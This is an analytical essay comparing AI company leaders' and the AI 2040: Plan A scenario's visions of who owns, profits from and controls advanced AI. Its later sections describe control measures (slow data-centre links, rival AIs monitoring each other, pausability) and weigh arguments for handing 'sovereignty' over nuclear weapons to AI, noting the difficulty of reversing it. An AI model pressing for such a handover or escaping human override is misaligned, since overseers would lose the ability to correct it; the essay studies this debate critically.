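By 2024 Altman was more confident about the technology. He suggested that superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days" (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days' away*). *The Intelligence Age* (Altman, 2024) also forecasts shared prosperity on a scale that seems unimaginable today, but it doesn't propose a tax or a fund.

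Altman comes closest to discussing ownership in a passage about infrastructure. He warns that if there are too few chips and too little energy, AI will be a scarce resource that people fight wars over and that "becomes mostly a tool for rich people". He describes the danger as a shortage and proposes building more infrastructure. OpenAI also wanted this, because it needed a great deal of computing power.

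More computing power would probably bring AI to more people, since even a selfish company wants more customers. But cheap AI doesn't give an income to people who lose their jobs to it, and the supply of land in city centers is fixed. The 2021 plan was a response to these problems.

Altman's essay leaves unclear who would own all this infrastructure, partly because the meaning of "we" shifts, as Barkett found it does in Amodei's essay too. In the first sentence, "we" will soon be able to do things that would have seemed like magic to our grandparents, so "we" must mean people in general. Later, Altman says that deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, succeeded because "we" devoted more and more resources to it. Here he can only mean the researchers who did the work and the companies and investors who paid for it. When he says that "we" have to build enough infrastructure, he could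 mean OpenAI, its suppliers, the American government or all of them.

The timing of the essay may help explain what Altman left out. Siegler, in *An AI Call to Arms*, wondered whether Altman had published it then to help close a funding round of more than $6 billion. If so, he may not have wanted to remind investors that he had once proposed taking 2.5% of their shares every year.

### The public wealth fund

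OpenAI published its policy paper on 6 April 2026. The web page that introduces it, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), describes the ideas as "ambitious, but intentionally early and exploratory". OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* summarises each idea in a sentence. Eleven are about the economy and nine are about safety and accountability.

The best-known proposal is a public wealth fund, a publicly managed fund that gives citizens a share of investment returns. Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* quotes the proposal at length. The fund would hold long-term investments in AI companies and in other businesses that use AI. It "could" pay the returns directly to citizens, including those who own no shares today. Gardels, who edits the magazine Noema, welcomes the idea and points out that the richest 10% of Americans own 93%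 of all equities.

OpenAI is vague about who would put money in, saying that policymakers and AI companies should "work together to determine how to best seed the Fund". A Fortune (2026) article was more definite, describing the fund as "seeded in part by AI companies themselves". Fortune also called it nationally managed, but the proposal does not name a body to run it or specify who would vote its shares. When Senator Bernie Sanders proposed his own AI wealth fund a few months later, another Fortune (2026) article asked who would choose the companies, where the money would come from and what would happen if their share prices fell. The same questions apply to OpenAI's fund.

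The size of the initial investment is crucial because this fund would pay out returns, while Altman's 2021 fund would have handed over the shares themselves. If the new fund started with $100 billion and paid out 4% a year, 250 million adults would get $16 each. To match the $13,600 of the 2021 plan, it would need $85 trillion, more than the American stock market was worth in 2025.

### Taxes and automatic help

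OpenAI's case for new taxes starts with the warning that AI could erode the tax base for Social Security, Medicaid and food assistance, as quoted in InvestmentNews' *OpenAI calls for taxing AI use to shore up fraying safety nets*. Social Security, the American state pension, relies mainly on wage taxes. A worker earning $60,000 and their employer together pay about $9,200 a year in payroll taxes. If software replaces the worker, those payments stop, and any tax on the employer's extra profit goes into the general budget instead.

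The paper suggests that policymakers "could" rely more on taxes on capital. The sentence that Fortune (2026) quoted on publication day lists higher taxes on large capital gains, corporate income and lasting returns from AI, and possible taxes on automated labour. It gives no rates. Altman had argued against taxing company profits in 2021, but the list includes such a tax.

OpenAI first wants existing programmes for people who lose work, such as unemployment insurance, to function well. Congress would also agree in advance on a temporary package of extra help, including cash, training and wage insurance (which covers part of the lost pay when someone has to take a worse-paid job). It would choose measures of disruption and set a threshold for each. As a hypothetical example, the payments might start without another vote once unemployment among office workers passed 8%.

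Buchanan would probably have liked the triggers best, because legislators would agree on the rule before anyone knew which industries would need it. *No "New Deal" for OpenAI*, a hostile essay that appeared the same day as the paper, calls them "genuinely interesting". But it objects that OpenAI proposes no measures, thresholds or source of funds, and expects companies to dispute the figures whenever a payment is due. A later Congress could also repeal the rule.

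### What would bind the developers

The safety half of the paper contains more about governing AI companies than either of Altman's essays, but much of that governance still relies on the companies' consent.

| Proposal | Would it bind AI companies? |
|---|---|
| Higher taxes on capital and AI returns | Yes, if Congress passes them |
| Public wealth fund | Unclear, since the companies would help decide how to fund it |
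| Automatic safety nets | No, they commit the government to pay |
| Audits before and after a model's release | Yes, at some future point, for a few models that pose national security risks |
| Reports of failures and near-misses | Unclear, since OpenAI does not say whether companies would have to report |
| Public-interest governance and charitable giving | No, the proposal is to "encourage" them |
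| Shorter working week | No, employers would get incentives to try it |

The audits are the strongest of these. If an auditor could stop a release, a company would no longer have sole control over its most capable models. OpenAI's summary says only that the country should "prepare for a future" in which such models require audits, and does not say what would happen if a model failed one.

The paper recommends that leading AI companies become public benefit corporations, whose directors must consider a stated public purpose alongside profit. It also recommends that the companies commit to "significant, long-term philanthropic or charitable giving". OpenAI had already adopted this legal form in an October 2025 restructuring that also removed its cap on investors' profits.

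*No "New Deal" for OpenAI* argues that the public benefit corporation form achieves very little, because a company only has to consider its public purpose and no shareholder has ever won a reported case to enforce one. The essay says this has been true for two decades in Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, but Delaware only passed its law in 2013. Enforcement is still weak, because only fairly large shareholders, not the general public, can sue a Delaware company for neglecting its public benefit.

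OpenAI also says that some systems may need to be "controlled for safety", and that taking part in the economy should not depend on access to the most powerful models. Ordinary people would therefore get useful, affordable AI, while someone else would decide who could use the most powerful models.

### Sharing the money after a few firms have it

OpenAI admits that the gains may concentrate in "a small number of firms like OpenAI". Its main proposals for addressing this risk are the taxes and the fund, which take effect after the firms have made the money.

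*No "New Deal" for OpenAI* traces how money would flow in the resulting economy. AI companies would take over much of the work that people did and keep the gains. The government would return part of those gains to people who lost their jobs. Many of them would retrain to care for children or the elderly, often on wages that the government also pays. These workers would own little, and their income would depend on the next government budget.

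One way to act earlier is to keep the AI market competitive. Korinek and Vipra, two economists who begin their study of that market with Altman's 2021 essay, look for policies that would do this. They examine the risk that the market will tip, leaving one firm or a few with nearly all of it. They also examine vertical integration, in which one company controls several stages of production, such as chips, models and the products built on them. None of OpenAI's twenty headings is about mergers, monopoly or vertical integration, although the company does want to help workers start businesses that use AI.

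A wealth fund could even make concentration harder to undo. If every citizen's payment depended on the profits of a few AI companies, a politician who wanted to break one up would threaten voters' income. The government would also be a large investor in companies it regulates. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Welcome to the Machine* objects to this sort of entanglement between business and the state on free-market grounds.

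The fund's defenders can reply that AI may be so expensive to develop that only a few firms can ever compete. If so, stopping concentration might be impossible or wasteful, and sharing the proceeds would be sensible. Norway, for example, did not try to create hundreds of small oil companies. But it taxes oil profits at about 78%, and OpenAI has not suggested any figure for AI.

### The charge that the paper is cover

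Other critics think the paper's real purpose is to keep regulation away. In *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a 'New Deal'*, Goldman (2026) collected several reactions on the day the paper appeared. The harshest came from Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the think tank Carnegie Endowment, who argued that changes this large will not happen without a huge political effort, and that publishing proposals for them without one is "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". He would rather the industry spent its lobbying money on the agenda.

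OpenAI's record gives the charge some support. Salvaggio (2026) points out in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial* that the company now proposes ideas it helped defeat in California. Tech Policy Press gives the example of SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of advanced AI submit safety plans and face liability for catastrophes. OpenAI opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it in 2024.

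Goldman also found more positive reactions. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that has clashed with OpenAI over state laws, called the paper "a real improvement" on the company's earlier documents and liked its ideas on audits and incident reports. Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, thought it deserved to be taken seriously because governments have fallen behind. She added that the conversation should not "end with the same company that started it".

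"Regulatory nihilism" is too strong a charge if it means opposing every rule. In a later statement on federal policy, OpenAI supported safety requirements for the "handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable systems, which would include OpenAI. The charge fits the economic proposals better, because there the company has promised almost nothing of its own. In April it committed only to a workshop in Washington, research grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credits for its own products.

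OpenAI answers most of these complaints by saying that the paper is "a starting point for discussion" that others can refine, challenge or choose from "through the democratic process". OpenAI had received more than 400 responses by 9 June. That status is a fair reason to leave out the details of an audit or a benefits programme, but a weaker reason to leave out a tax rate, because Altman had already published one in a 2021 essay that was also meant to start a discussion.

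### The New Deal as a reason for optimism

OpenAI gives one argument for expecting governments to act. It says the United States has done this before, in the Progressive Era and the New Deal, when new labour protections and safety nets followed industrialisation.

*No "New Deal" for OpenAI* replies that industry accepted those reforms only after decades of strikes, some of which ended in gunfire, and after workers had gained enough votes and bargaining power to force a settlement. According to the essay, OpenAI's paper uses the word "union" once and never mentions collective bargaining.

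This objection is more serious for AI than for earlier technologies because, as Amodei also fears, people lose political power once the economy no longer needs their work, since a strike would then achieve nothing. They would still have their votes, and some politicians are interested in a fund. Donald Trump signed an executive order in February 2025 calling for a national wealth fund, and Sanders wants one for AI. Prospect says any idea that unites Trump, Sanders and Altman is probably "too good to be true", and suggests that the companies may be offering a bribe to avoid regulation.

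### The codes for the three texts

| Assumption | *Moore's Law for Everything*, 2021 | *The Intelligence Age*, 2024 | OpenAI's policy paper, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent developer | Not needed: an ordinary company would pay the tax because the law required it | Left unsaid | Stated as a condition: companies should adopt public-interest governance |
| Cooperative government, at home | Stated as a condition: policy has to change drastically | Left unsaid | Argued for: the New Deal shows that democracies can respond |
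| Cooperative government, abroad | Not needed: the fund pays Americans, and the tax follows American revenue | Left unsaid | Stated as a condition: countries should share information about risks and respond to crises together |
| Voluntary redistribution | Not needed: the tax is compulsory | Left unsaid | Stated as a condition: companies should give to charity and help to seed the fund |

Some of these codes are close calls. If Congress paid for the 2026 fund entirely through taxes, Americans would not need the companies' generosity, and the last code would change to "not needed". The 2024 essay would depend on less if competition made AI so cheap that everyone could live well on very little, but Altman does not argue this. The 2021 essay scores well partly because the test assumes a company that obeys the law. Altman never considers a company too powerful for Congress to tax.

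Over five years the proposals became broader and less binding. The 2021 plan had one mechanism, which set what companies owed. The 2026 paper covers audits, accidents, working hours and international cooperation, and it gives far more weight to the risks of AI. But under its proposals, the companies would help decide what they pay.

OpenAI also had much more to lose by then. *No "New Deal" for OpenAI* reports that in April 2026 the company was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of close to $1 trillion and had annualised revenue of $25 billion. At that valuation, Altman's original tax would have cost its shareholders about $25 billion in shares every year.

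## Promises that everyone will have their own AI

OpenAI's public wealth fund would give citizens a share of the returns from AI, while some company leaders promise them their own AI. If everyone had a powerful assistant, everyone would seem to share control of the technology.

Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, an essay Mark Zuckerberg published in July 2025, describes a future in which each person directs a superintelligence towards what they value in their own life, often through glasses that capture what the wearer sees and hears. It contrasts this with a vision it attributes to unnamed competitors, in which superintelligence automates all valuable work under central direction and humanity lives "on a dole of its output". Karpf (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg is Out of Ideas*, complained that Zuckerberg had managed "to say almost nothing at all".

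Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, promises a "perfect and cheap" AI companion for everyone who wants one. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) also calls for specialised systems for medicine and energy, because he thinks they would be easier to contain than one highly autonomous general system. The essay also announced Microsoft as a new competitor in advanced AI. Until then, according to Fortune (2025), the company's deal with OpenAI had barred it from doing its own research into human-level general AI and capped the size of the models it could train.

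Sam Altman made a related argument in October 2026 on the Cheeky Pint podcast episode *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*. In *AI: OpenAI's 'Trillion AIs' Future*, Parekh (2026) quotes him as preferring "a trillion AIs of slightly superhuman intelligence" to one AI with an IQ of a trillion.

### Five powers

"Having your own AI" can mean any of five things:

- using it
- customising it, by giving it instructions, a personality and a memory
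- owning a copy of its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and a computer that can run them
- deciding how developers train it, including what it refuses to do
- switching it off, or cutting off someone's access.

People can have access to an AI, including the ability to customise it, without controlling how it is trained or who may use it. Someone who owns a copy controls that copy but has no say over the next model.

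| Power | Zuckerberg, 2025 | Suleyman, 2025 | Altman, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using it | Users | Users | Users |
| Customising it | Users, who "direct" it | Users, within limits on what the AI may do | Users, within limits that OpenAI and app developers set |
| Owning weights and hardware | Meta, which builds the infrastructure and chooses which weights to publish | Not discussed, so Microsoft by default | Not discussed, so OpenAI by default |
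| Deciding how to train it | Not discussed, so Meta by default | Microsoft, which welcomes outside "accountability and oversight" | OpenAI, though Altman wants democratic processes for key decisions |
| Switching it off or cutting off access | Not discussed, so Meta by default | "Humanity" stays in control, but Suleyman does not say who acts for it | Not discussed, so OpenAI by default |

Altman's column also draws on OpenAI's rulebook for its models, which Parekh summarises, and on Altman (2026), in *Our principles*.

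In all three men's visions, users get access and the company keeps most of the control. Suleyman's essay is several times as long as Zuckerberg's, so he had more room to discuss ownership. He asks who gets to judge whether developers are working for humanity, but doesn't answer. His companion would also "push back in your best interests", and Microsoft would have to decide during training what those interests are.

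### When the terms of service change

A hypothetical tenant, Ana, uses a free AI assistant that runs on a company's servers. For two years it has handled her email, her budget and a dispute with her landlord. Then the company announces new terms. Free users will get a smaller model, the assistant may recommend products from paying partners, and it will no longer draft legal letters.

Ana can still use an assistant, but a worse one. She can tell it to ignore the partners' products if the company provides that setting. She has no copy of the old model, so she cannot keep using it. She had no vote on the new training and may never notice that it has changed the advice she gets. If she rejects the terms, she loses the assistant in the middle of her dispute.

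Ana's best protection is that she can switch to another assistant. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) argues that AI models lack the lock-in of operating systems, so switching between them can be almost effortless. That is probably true for someone who asks a chatbot occasional questions. But Ana's assistant is useful because it remembers two years of her life. Unless she can take that memory with her, the assistant becomes harder to leave as it becomes more personal.

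A company might have a good reason to change its terms. In *Our principles*, Altman says OpenAI may at times have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience", for instance if a model made it easier to create a new pathogen. He promises to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change. Ana would then know about the change, but she still could not refuse it.

### The case for many AIs

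A second Zuckerberg essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026), makes the fullest argument for spreading access. He argues that no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone, because people want incompatible things. He also thinks history gives little reason to hope that an absolute power will provide for people kindly. He proposes a balance of power in which people and institutions with competing interests check one another.

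He illustrates it with lawyers. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, courts would decide more cases on their merits. Similarly, one person with a superhuman hacker could break into almost any system, but if everyone had one, people would use them to find and repair the weaknesses first.

Altman's reasoning is similar. According to Parekh, he thinks that despite its flaws, society is robust because many people collaborate and keep each other in check, and he now hopes that teams of AIs will do the same. Naam, who does not run an AI company, adds that several competing developers are much safer than one, even if none of them publishes its weights. He would like researchers to use each developer's AI to check the others'.

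The strongest version of this argument doesn't require anyone to be benevolent. A company that wants customers has a reason to keep its assistants loyal to them because, as Zuckerberg points out, people won't trust an agent with sensitive tasks if it acts against them. A company that cheats might lose users when a competitor's AI exposes it. This is the kind of remedy Buchanan recommended.

### Who owns the many AIs

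The argument depends on the AIs being independent of one another. Suppose Ana and her landlord both use an AI lawyer made by Meta. Each may get excellent advice. But if Ana sues Meta, Meta has trained her lawyer and can switch it off. She needs a lawyer from another developer, so her protection depends on the number of independent developers, not the number of assistants they run.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, objected to the promise that everyone will have their own AI in an interview with Rodriguez. He argued that if a few companies' models run as millions of copies, roughly ten minds end up making almost all the decisions.

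Copies of the same AI are poor checks on each other. Suppose an AI has a one-in-ten chance of missing a flaw in a contract. If ten independent AIs read the contract, the chance that all ten miss the flaw is one in ten billion. If ten identical copies read it in the same way, the chance is still one in ten. Real systems fall between these extremes, because copies with different instructions behave differently, while developers train competing models on much of the same text.

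Unequal access to computing power is a second problem. Meta plans to offer free versions and auction extra computing power, which Zuckerberg says will direct capacity to whatever people collectively find most valuable. But an auction measures value by what people will pay, and a landlord with forty buildings can pay more than a tenant. If extra computing power produces better legal arguments, the richer side will usually have the better superintelligent lawyer, even though everyone will have one.

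Zuckerberg recognises a more serious version of this problem. A self-improving AI might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity, and could then outweigh everyone else combined. He proposes that AI companies and cloud providers commit the "significant majority" of their computing power to people's own goals.

By Zuckerberg's own figure, giving users a majority of computing power would not be enough to keep the balance. Suppose users get 99% of the world's computing power and one self-improving system gets 1%. If that system becomes 100 times as efficient, it can do slightly more than all the users together. The balance would survive only if everyone else soon learned the same methods, or if several companies made the breakthrough at about the same time. Zuckerberg suggests the second possibility, and says elsewhere in the essay that competitors copy most innovations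 within months. But he proposes no law to enforce the commitment on computing power, so his argument relies on companies to keep a promise, even though it began by rejecting trust in benevolent power.

Some dangers also favour the attacker however widely people share the technology. A program can repair software everywhere in hours, but a vaccine takes much longer to make and distribute. In its introduction to AI Futures, OpenAI argues against "the most radical decentralization" because it thinks the balance is wrong if any malicious individual can easily harm millions. Naam says he would reconsider if he believed a single model could pose a material risk of extinction.

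In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, say that competition helps prevent a concentration of power, but they also want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

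Altman had discussed enforcement with his staff a month earlier. According to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, he described three proposals for developing AI safely, one of which involved a single dominant firm. Huxiu's *奥特曼内部讲话曝光* (2026), which summarises that report, says he rejected the single firm and preferred an inspection agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. He also said OpenAI must not fall behind in the meantime. A system of many AIs would then depend on governments agreeing to inspections and, until they do, on companies that are still racing one another.

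### What open weights would add

A company can publish a model's weights for anyone to download. If the company that provides Ana's AI had done so, she could have kept the old model, which would draft legal letters, and the company could not have altered her copy or cut it off. She could also have paid someone to train it further, and independent researchers could have examined it for hidden loyalties.

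Ana would still need hardware. Meta's largest open model from 2026 has 816 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Even compressed to four bits each, they take up about 408 gigabytes, roughly 25 times the memory of a 16-gigabyte laptop. She could rent a server instead, and if its owner cut her off, she could take her copy to another provider.

Open weights would not give Ana a say in how the developer trained the original model, or the means to train a successor. *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay on the politics of AI, contrasts the computers of the 1970s, which became smaller and more widely distributed, with today's AI systems, which are growing larger and moving into bigger data centres. Ana's copy would gradually fall behind, and the developer could decide not to publish the next model's weights.

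The same permanence makes open weights risky. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in a published model cannot take the model back.

### What Meta did with its weights

In the 2025 essay, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, Nolan (2025) took this as a sign that Meta might publish less. Zuckerberg's promise in the 2026 essay to "resume" releasing some open models supports that reading.

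Meta released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, the same day. SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) reports that it has 30 billion parameters, and Geo News' *Meta launches new AI model Muse Glimmer as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) describes it as much smaller than the leading models. In October Meta released a far larger model, Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says it runs on high-end Apple desktop computers.

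So Meta kept its promise within about two months, and people with expensive computers gained a power that the 2025 essay had not guaranteed them. But Meta's users had no say when it stopped publishing weights or when it started again. The company also had commercial reasons to favour openness. Zuckerberg wants American law to let developers train models on other models' outputs, which would help any company that is behind its competitors.

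Zuckerberg has proposed one check on himself. He says that neither he nor anyone else should be the sole decision-maker on superintelligence, and that Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model meets them. This is more than either 2025 essay offers, but it is a weak check because Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace the directors. The review also concerns whether a model is safe to release, and gives users no right to keep one.

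### The codes for the two essays

| Assumption | *Personal Superintelligence*, 2025 | *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolent developer | Stated as a condition: Meta will put power in people's hands and must be "rigorous" about risks | Stated as a condition: the industry must change its approach and put humans first |
| Cooperative government, at home | Left unsaid: Zuckerberg fears AI that replaces "large swaths of society" but names no law to prevent it | Stated as a condition: companies and governments must coordinate |
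| Cooperative government, abroad | Left unsaid: "everyone" includes people whose governments might block Meta's products | Stated as a condition: every government must help to contain AI, permanently |
| Voluntary redistribution | Not needed: advertising could pay for free access | Left unsaid: treatment is available "everywhere", but Suleyman does not say who pays |

Zuckerberg's 2026 essay is the first place he gives reasons for trusting a balance of power, but it is not one of the twenty documents. If it were included, several of his codes might change to "argued for".

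Zuckerberg's last code is the hardest to assign. An ordinary company could give billions of people a free assistant without being generous, just as Meta already offers its social networks for free. But advertisers would then be paying for an assistant that is supposed to serve only its user, so the future he describes would depend even more on Meta putting the user first.

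## AI 2040: Plan A and the proposal to hand control to AI

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year scenario to 2040, is largely about the negotiations that would produce a good future, which company leaders mostly leave out when they describe one. It comes from the AI Futures Project, the American nonprofit where Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues also wrote *AI 2027*, which ended in human extinction or rule by a few. The new scenario came out on 9 July 2026 and is 90 pages long as a PDF, according to Timewell, a Japanese website. It also sketches four alternatives: sabotaging China's AI projects, using part of America's lead to work on safety, racing at full speed, and halting indefinitely.

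*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's launch post, presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, developers would have built superintelligence in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not acted to delay it until 2040.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of both scenarios, summarises the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). He says the authors allowed themselves one large liberty in assuming that the United States makes only good choices, while every other country follows its own interests, even when that means working against America.

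### The agreement with China

The scenario begins in the late 2020s, when a series of alarming AI releases convinces the American government that it is losing control of events. Its analysts warn that China will overtake America if America slows down alone, so the president proposes that the two countries regulate AI jointly.

Alexander says China might accept because its leaders have similar fears about disruption and disaster, and because China is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

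Neither country trusts the other, so "AI 2040: Plan A" proposes a deal meant to hold even if both try to cheat. The deal controls AI chips, which only a few companies design and only a few factories make. Inspectors in the factories ensure that new chips go only to licensed customers. The governments trace existing chips through sales records and by finding the huge data centres that house most of them. Plan A estimates that this would locate 98.5% of existing chips. All these chips, new and existing, then go to licensed data centres, where monitoring equipment shows each country what the other is training. Alexander says this equipment would take a year or two to get ready.

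The missing 1.5% could eventually give China a decisive advantage. "AI 2040: Plan A" calculates that this would take more than a decade, assuming that China hides as many chips as it can and secretly trains a military AI on them.

That estimate depends on two opposing trends. The hidden share shrinks as factories make more chips. If the monitored stock doubled every year, 1.5% would fall to about 0.05% in five years. But better software lets the same chips do more, and the hundredfold gain in efficiency that worries Zuckerberg would more than offset that drop if the cheats alone had it.

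The plan also includes what the essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* calls "radical transparency" about how companies train AI. This would make it harder to gain a secret lead in software, but anyone with hidden chips could also use the published methods.

If inspection fails, "AI 2040: Plan A" relies on deterrence, which it calls "mutually assured compute destruction". In response to a critique of the plan by the research organisation Forethought, one reader wrote that it is unclear how fast a country that broke the deal could gain a decisive advantage, so the other side would not know how long it had to respond. Another reader suggested that many small sites might be safer than a few enormous ones, which are easier to inspect but also easier to attack.

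### Slower development, shared more widely

Under the agreement, the two governments set a ceiling on how capable AI may be and raise it at the same pace in both countries. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek still train and sell models, but only in the monitored data centres. People everywhere can use these models. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, say one aim is to avoid concentrating unprecedented power in a few hands.

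In the mid-2030s, AI development pauses at about the level of the best human experts. Researchers then use these systems to work out how to make more powerful ones safe. Alexander gives this stage about ten years, but the scenario's dates leave closer to five years.

Safety at this stage does not depend on the AI being trustworthy. The data centres' connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and guards search people for USB drives. AIs from other companies and countries watch each model and report anything suspicious to humans. Because the most capable models exist only in known places, governments could pause them if something went wrong. But nobody can withdraw published research, such as a training method, once others have read it.

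Other countries join as what Alexander calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". In return for following the rules, they get data centres, access to the models and a share of the wealth. Alexander admits that the United States and China could manage without them and describes the offer as "a nice gesture". A poor country's share would therefore depend on the two powers' generosity.

The countries also agree to keep AI-driven industry inside special economic zones that they all monitor, partly because unequal growth could restart the arms race. Alexander imagines America's economy growing by 150% a year and China's by 100%. If they started at the same size, America's would be about nine times as large as China's after ten years.

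### The Citizen's Dividend

Webull's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* quotes a passage from the scenario in which companies are running 60 million AI agents at 20 times human speed by 2033. In an hour, those agents would do as much work as 1.2 billion people, about seven times the American workforce. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans still have paid work by the mid-2030s. That would be around 27 million people, compared with roughly 160 million now.

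The government responds with a Citizen's Dividend, a yearly payment to everyone. According to Alexander, it starts at $25,000 in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, though Webull gives $1 million for 2035. AI 2040 ties the payment to computing power, so it rises as factories make more chips.

These figures are hard to read as ordinary dollars. They rise 64-fold in two years, from $25,000 to $1.6 million. Paying the larger sum to 340 million people would take $544 trillion a year, about 18 times what the American economy produced in 2025. Growth in the scenario reaches triple digits, so the economy at least doubles in a year, but two doublings would only make it four times as large. Alexander says the amounts are adjusted for extreme deflation, so they probably reflect how cheap computing has become more than how many houses a family could buy.

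In a footnote quoted in a reader's comment under the launch post, AI 2040: Plan A forecasts that world output will grow "200x orders of magnitude" during the 2030s, which would add about 200 zeros. The reader suspected a typo. The same footnote forecasts that wealth per person will rise about 200 times, so the intended figure for output is clearly 200-fold growth, an average of 70% a year for ten years.

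According to the same footnote, the dividend makes the average human 200 times richer. But the average would rise just as much if one person owned everything. The dividend matters to the typical person, who outside America would be relying on the "nice gesture".

Alexander expects readers to doubt that politicians would pass such a programme. The authors answer that AI advisers with a good forecasting record would show voters and politicians which policies work. This would help a legislator who misjudges a policy's effects, but it would do less to stop one who understands them and benefits from the worse policy, the kind of politician Buchanan had in mind.

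### The political conditions that remain

Plan A explains points that most company essays take for granted, including why a rival would sign an agreement and how each side would catch the other cheating. Alexander also considers how long such an agreement might last. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026, and he says the nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years.

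The Iran deal broke down after the United States withdrew. Plan A assumes that America always chooses well, which rules out that kind of decision. An ordinary American government would have less reason than China to sign Plan A's deal, because it would be giving up its lead. Anthropic's *2028* recommends extending that lead. One reader of Forethought's critique praised it for showing how the deal would empower China, and asked how to design one that preserves the current balance of power.

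A president would accept a tie only if the race itself seemed more dangerous than losing the lead. A reader calls this an unstated assumption in another comment under the AI Futures Project's post. By 2028, political leaders would have to believe that there is a race to superintelligence and that AI policy is inseparable from China policy. The reader thinks most politicians see AI and China as unrelated subjects.

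AI 2040: Plan A expects crises to change politicians' minds. Alexander cites Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in a crisis, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready then shapes the future. But several plans may be ready, and a serious cyberattack could just as easily persuade a government to race faster for better defences.

The same commenter doubts that any government that believed superintelligence was this dangerous would let private firms own it. The US government already has some legal power to direct industry under the Defense Production Act. AI companies are also unpopular, so a candidate who promised to take them over would have a simple message.

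Nationalisation would not necessarily end the agreement with China, because inspectors can count chips no matter who owns the data centre. But it would remove one of the plan's safeguards, which is that rival companies' AIs are supposed to watch each other. If each government owned all of its country's AI, the main outside check on how it treated its citizens would be inspectors from the other superpower, who might not care.

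Even willing governments would have to keep making decisions together. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* calls the plan "only half of a deal" because it details how to make computing power visible but includes no decision procedures. For example, Washington might want to raise the capability ceiling when Beijing thought the newest models were unsafe.

### What the AI would take over

A later president or Chinese leader could still abandon all of this. Plan A therefore ends with a handover to AI that would remove that choice. Around 2040, researchers become very confident that the AIs are aligned with what people intend. Governments then give the AIs what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" and keep the "policy layer". Politicians would still make day-to-day decisions, but an AI would control the nuclear missiles and refuse to launch them for someone attempting a coup.

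Plan A depends on governments continuing to cooperate until the handover, and on the AI afterwards. The AI then fills the role that the company essays give to a benevolent developer.

The AIs that receive this power are roughly as capable as top human experts. Superintelligence comes later, and Alexander says the scenario places it in 2040 only for the sake of the story. If the AIs said they needed until 2100 to be sure it was safe, he would give them that long.

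The two layers would be hard to separate. To recognise a coup, the AI would have to interpret the constitution. If two candidates claimed to have won the same election, it would have to decide which one could command the armed forces, and would in effect choose the president.

The handover may also be impossible to reverse. Before it, people can switch the models off. Afterwards, they could take back the missiles only if the AI agreed or if its designers had given humans a way to overrule it. A coup leader might use the same override, so the more securely the AI prevents a coup, the harder it is for a legitimate government to correct the AI.

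### The argument for handover

Alexander defended the idea more generally in "Against Against Handover", which describes several versions of it. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, understands him to favour the fifth, titled "God". If people built a godlike AI and determined "to our own satisfaction" that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. This hands over much more than Plan A does, where humans still make policy.

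Supporters argue that once an AI can cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to give it control is irrational or even unethical. According to Mills (2026), in *AI leaders push back on Anthropic vision*, they compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less if statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers.

The analogy works for tasks with an agreed measure of success. Nearly everyone wants fewer crashes, but people disagree about how much liberty to give up for safety, and accident statistics can't settle that. Passengers can also choose another car.

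A better argument for handover is that leaving humans in charge is dangerous too. Alexander attributes nuclear war, coups and broken agreements to "misaligned humans", and people could cause such disasters as long as they hold power. If the risk of a catastrophic war were 1% a year, for example, the chance of at least one in a century would be about 63%. Opponents of handover need another way to reduce that risk, or a reason to accept it.

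### Consent and democracy

Teslo's main objection is political. After a full handover, people might live comfortably in a civilisation whose direction they no longer decided. Teslo finds it hard to see what democracy would mean there, or when most of humanity would have consented to the handover.

Someone building AI at a leading company told Teslo that rule by AI was not his preferred outcome, but he could see no other option. People who see no alternative have little reason to ask anyone's permission. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover, and says the idea is extremely unpopular with the general public.

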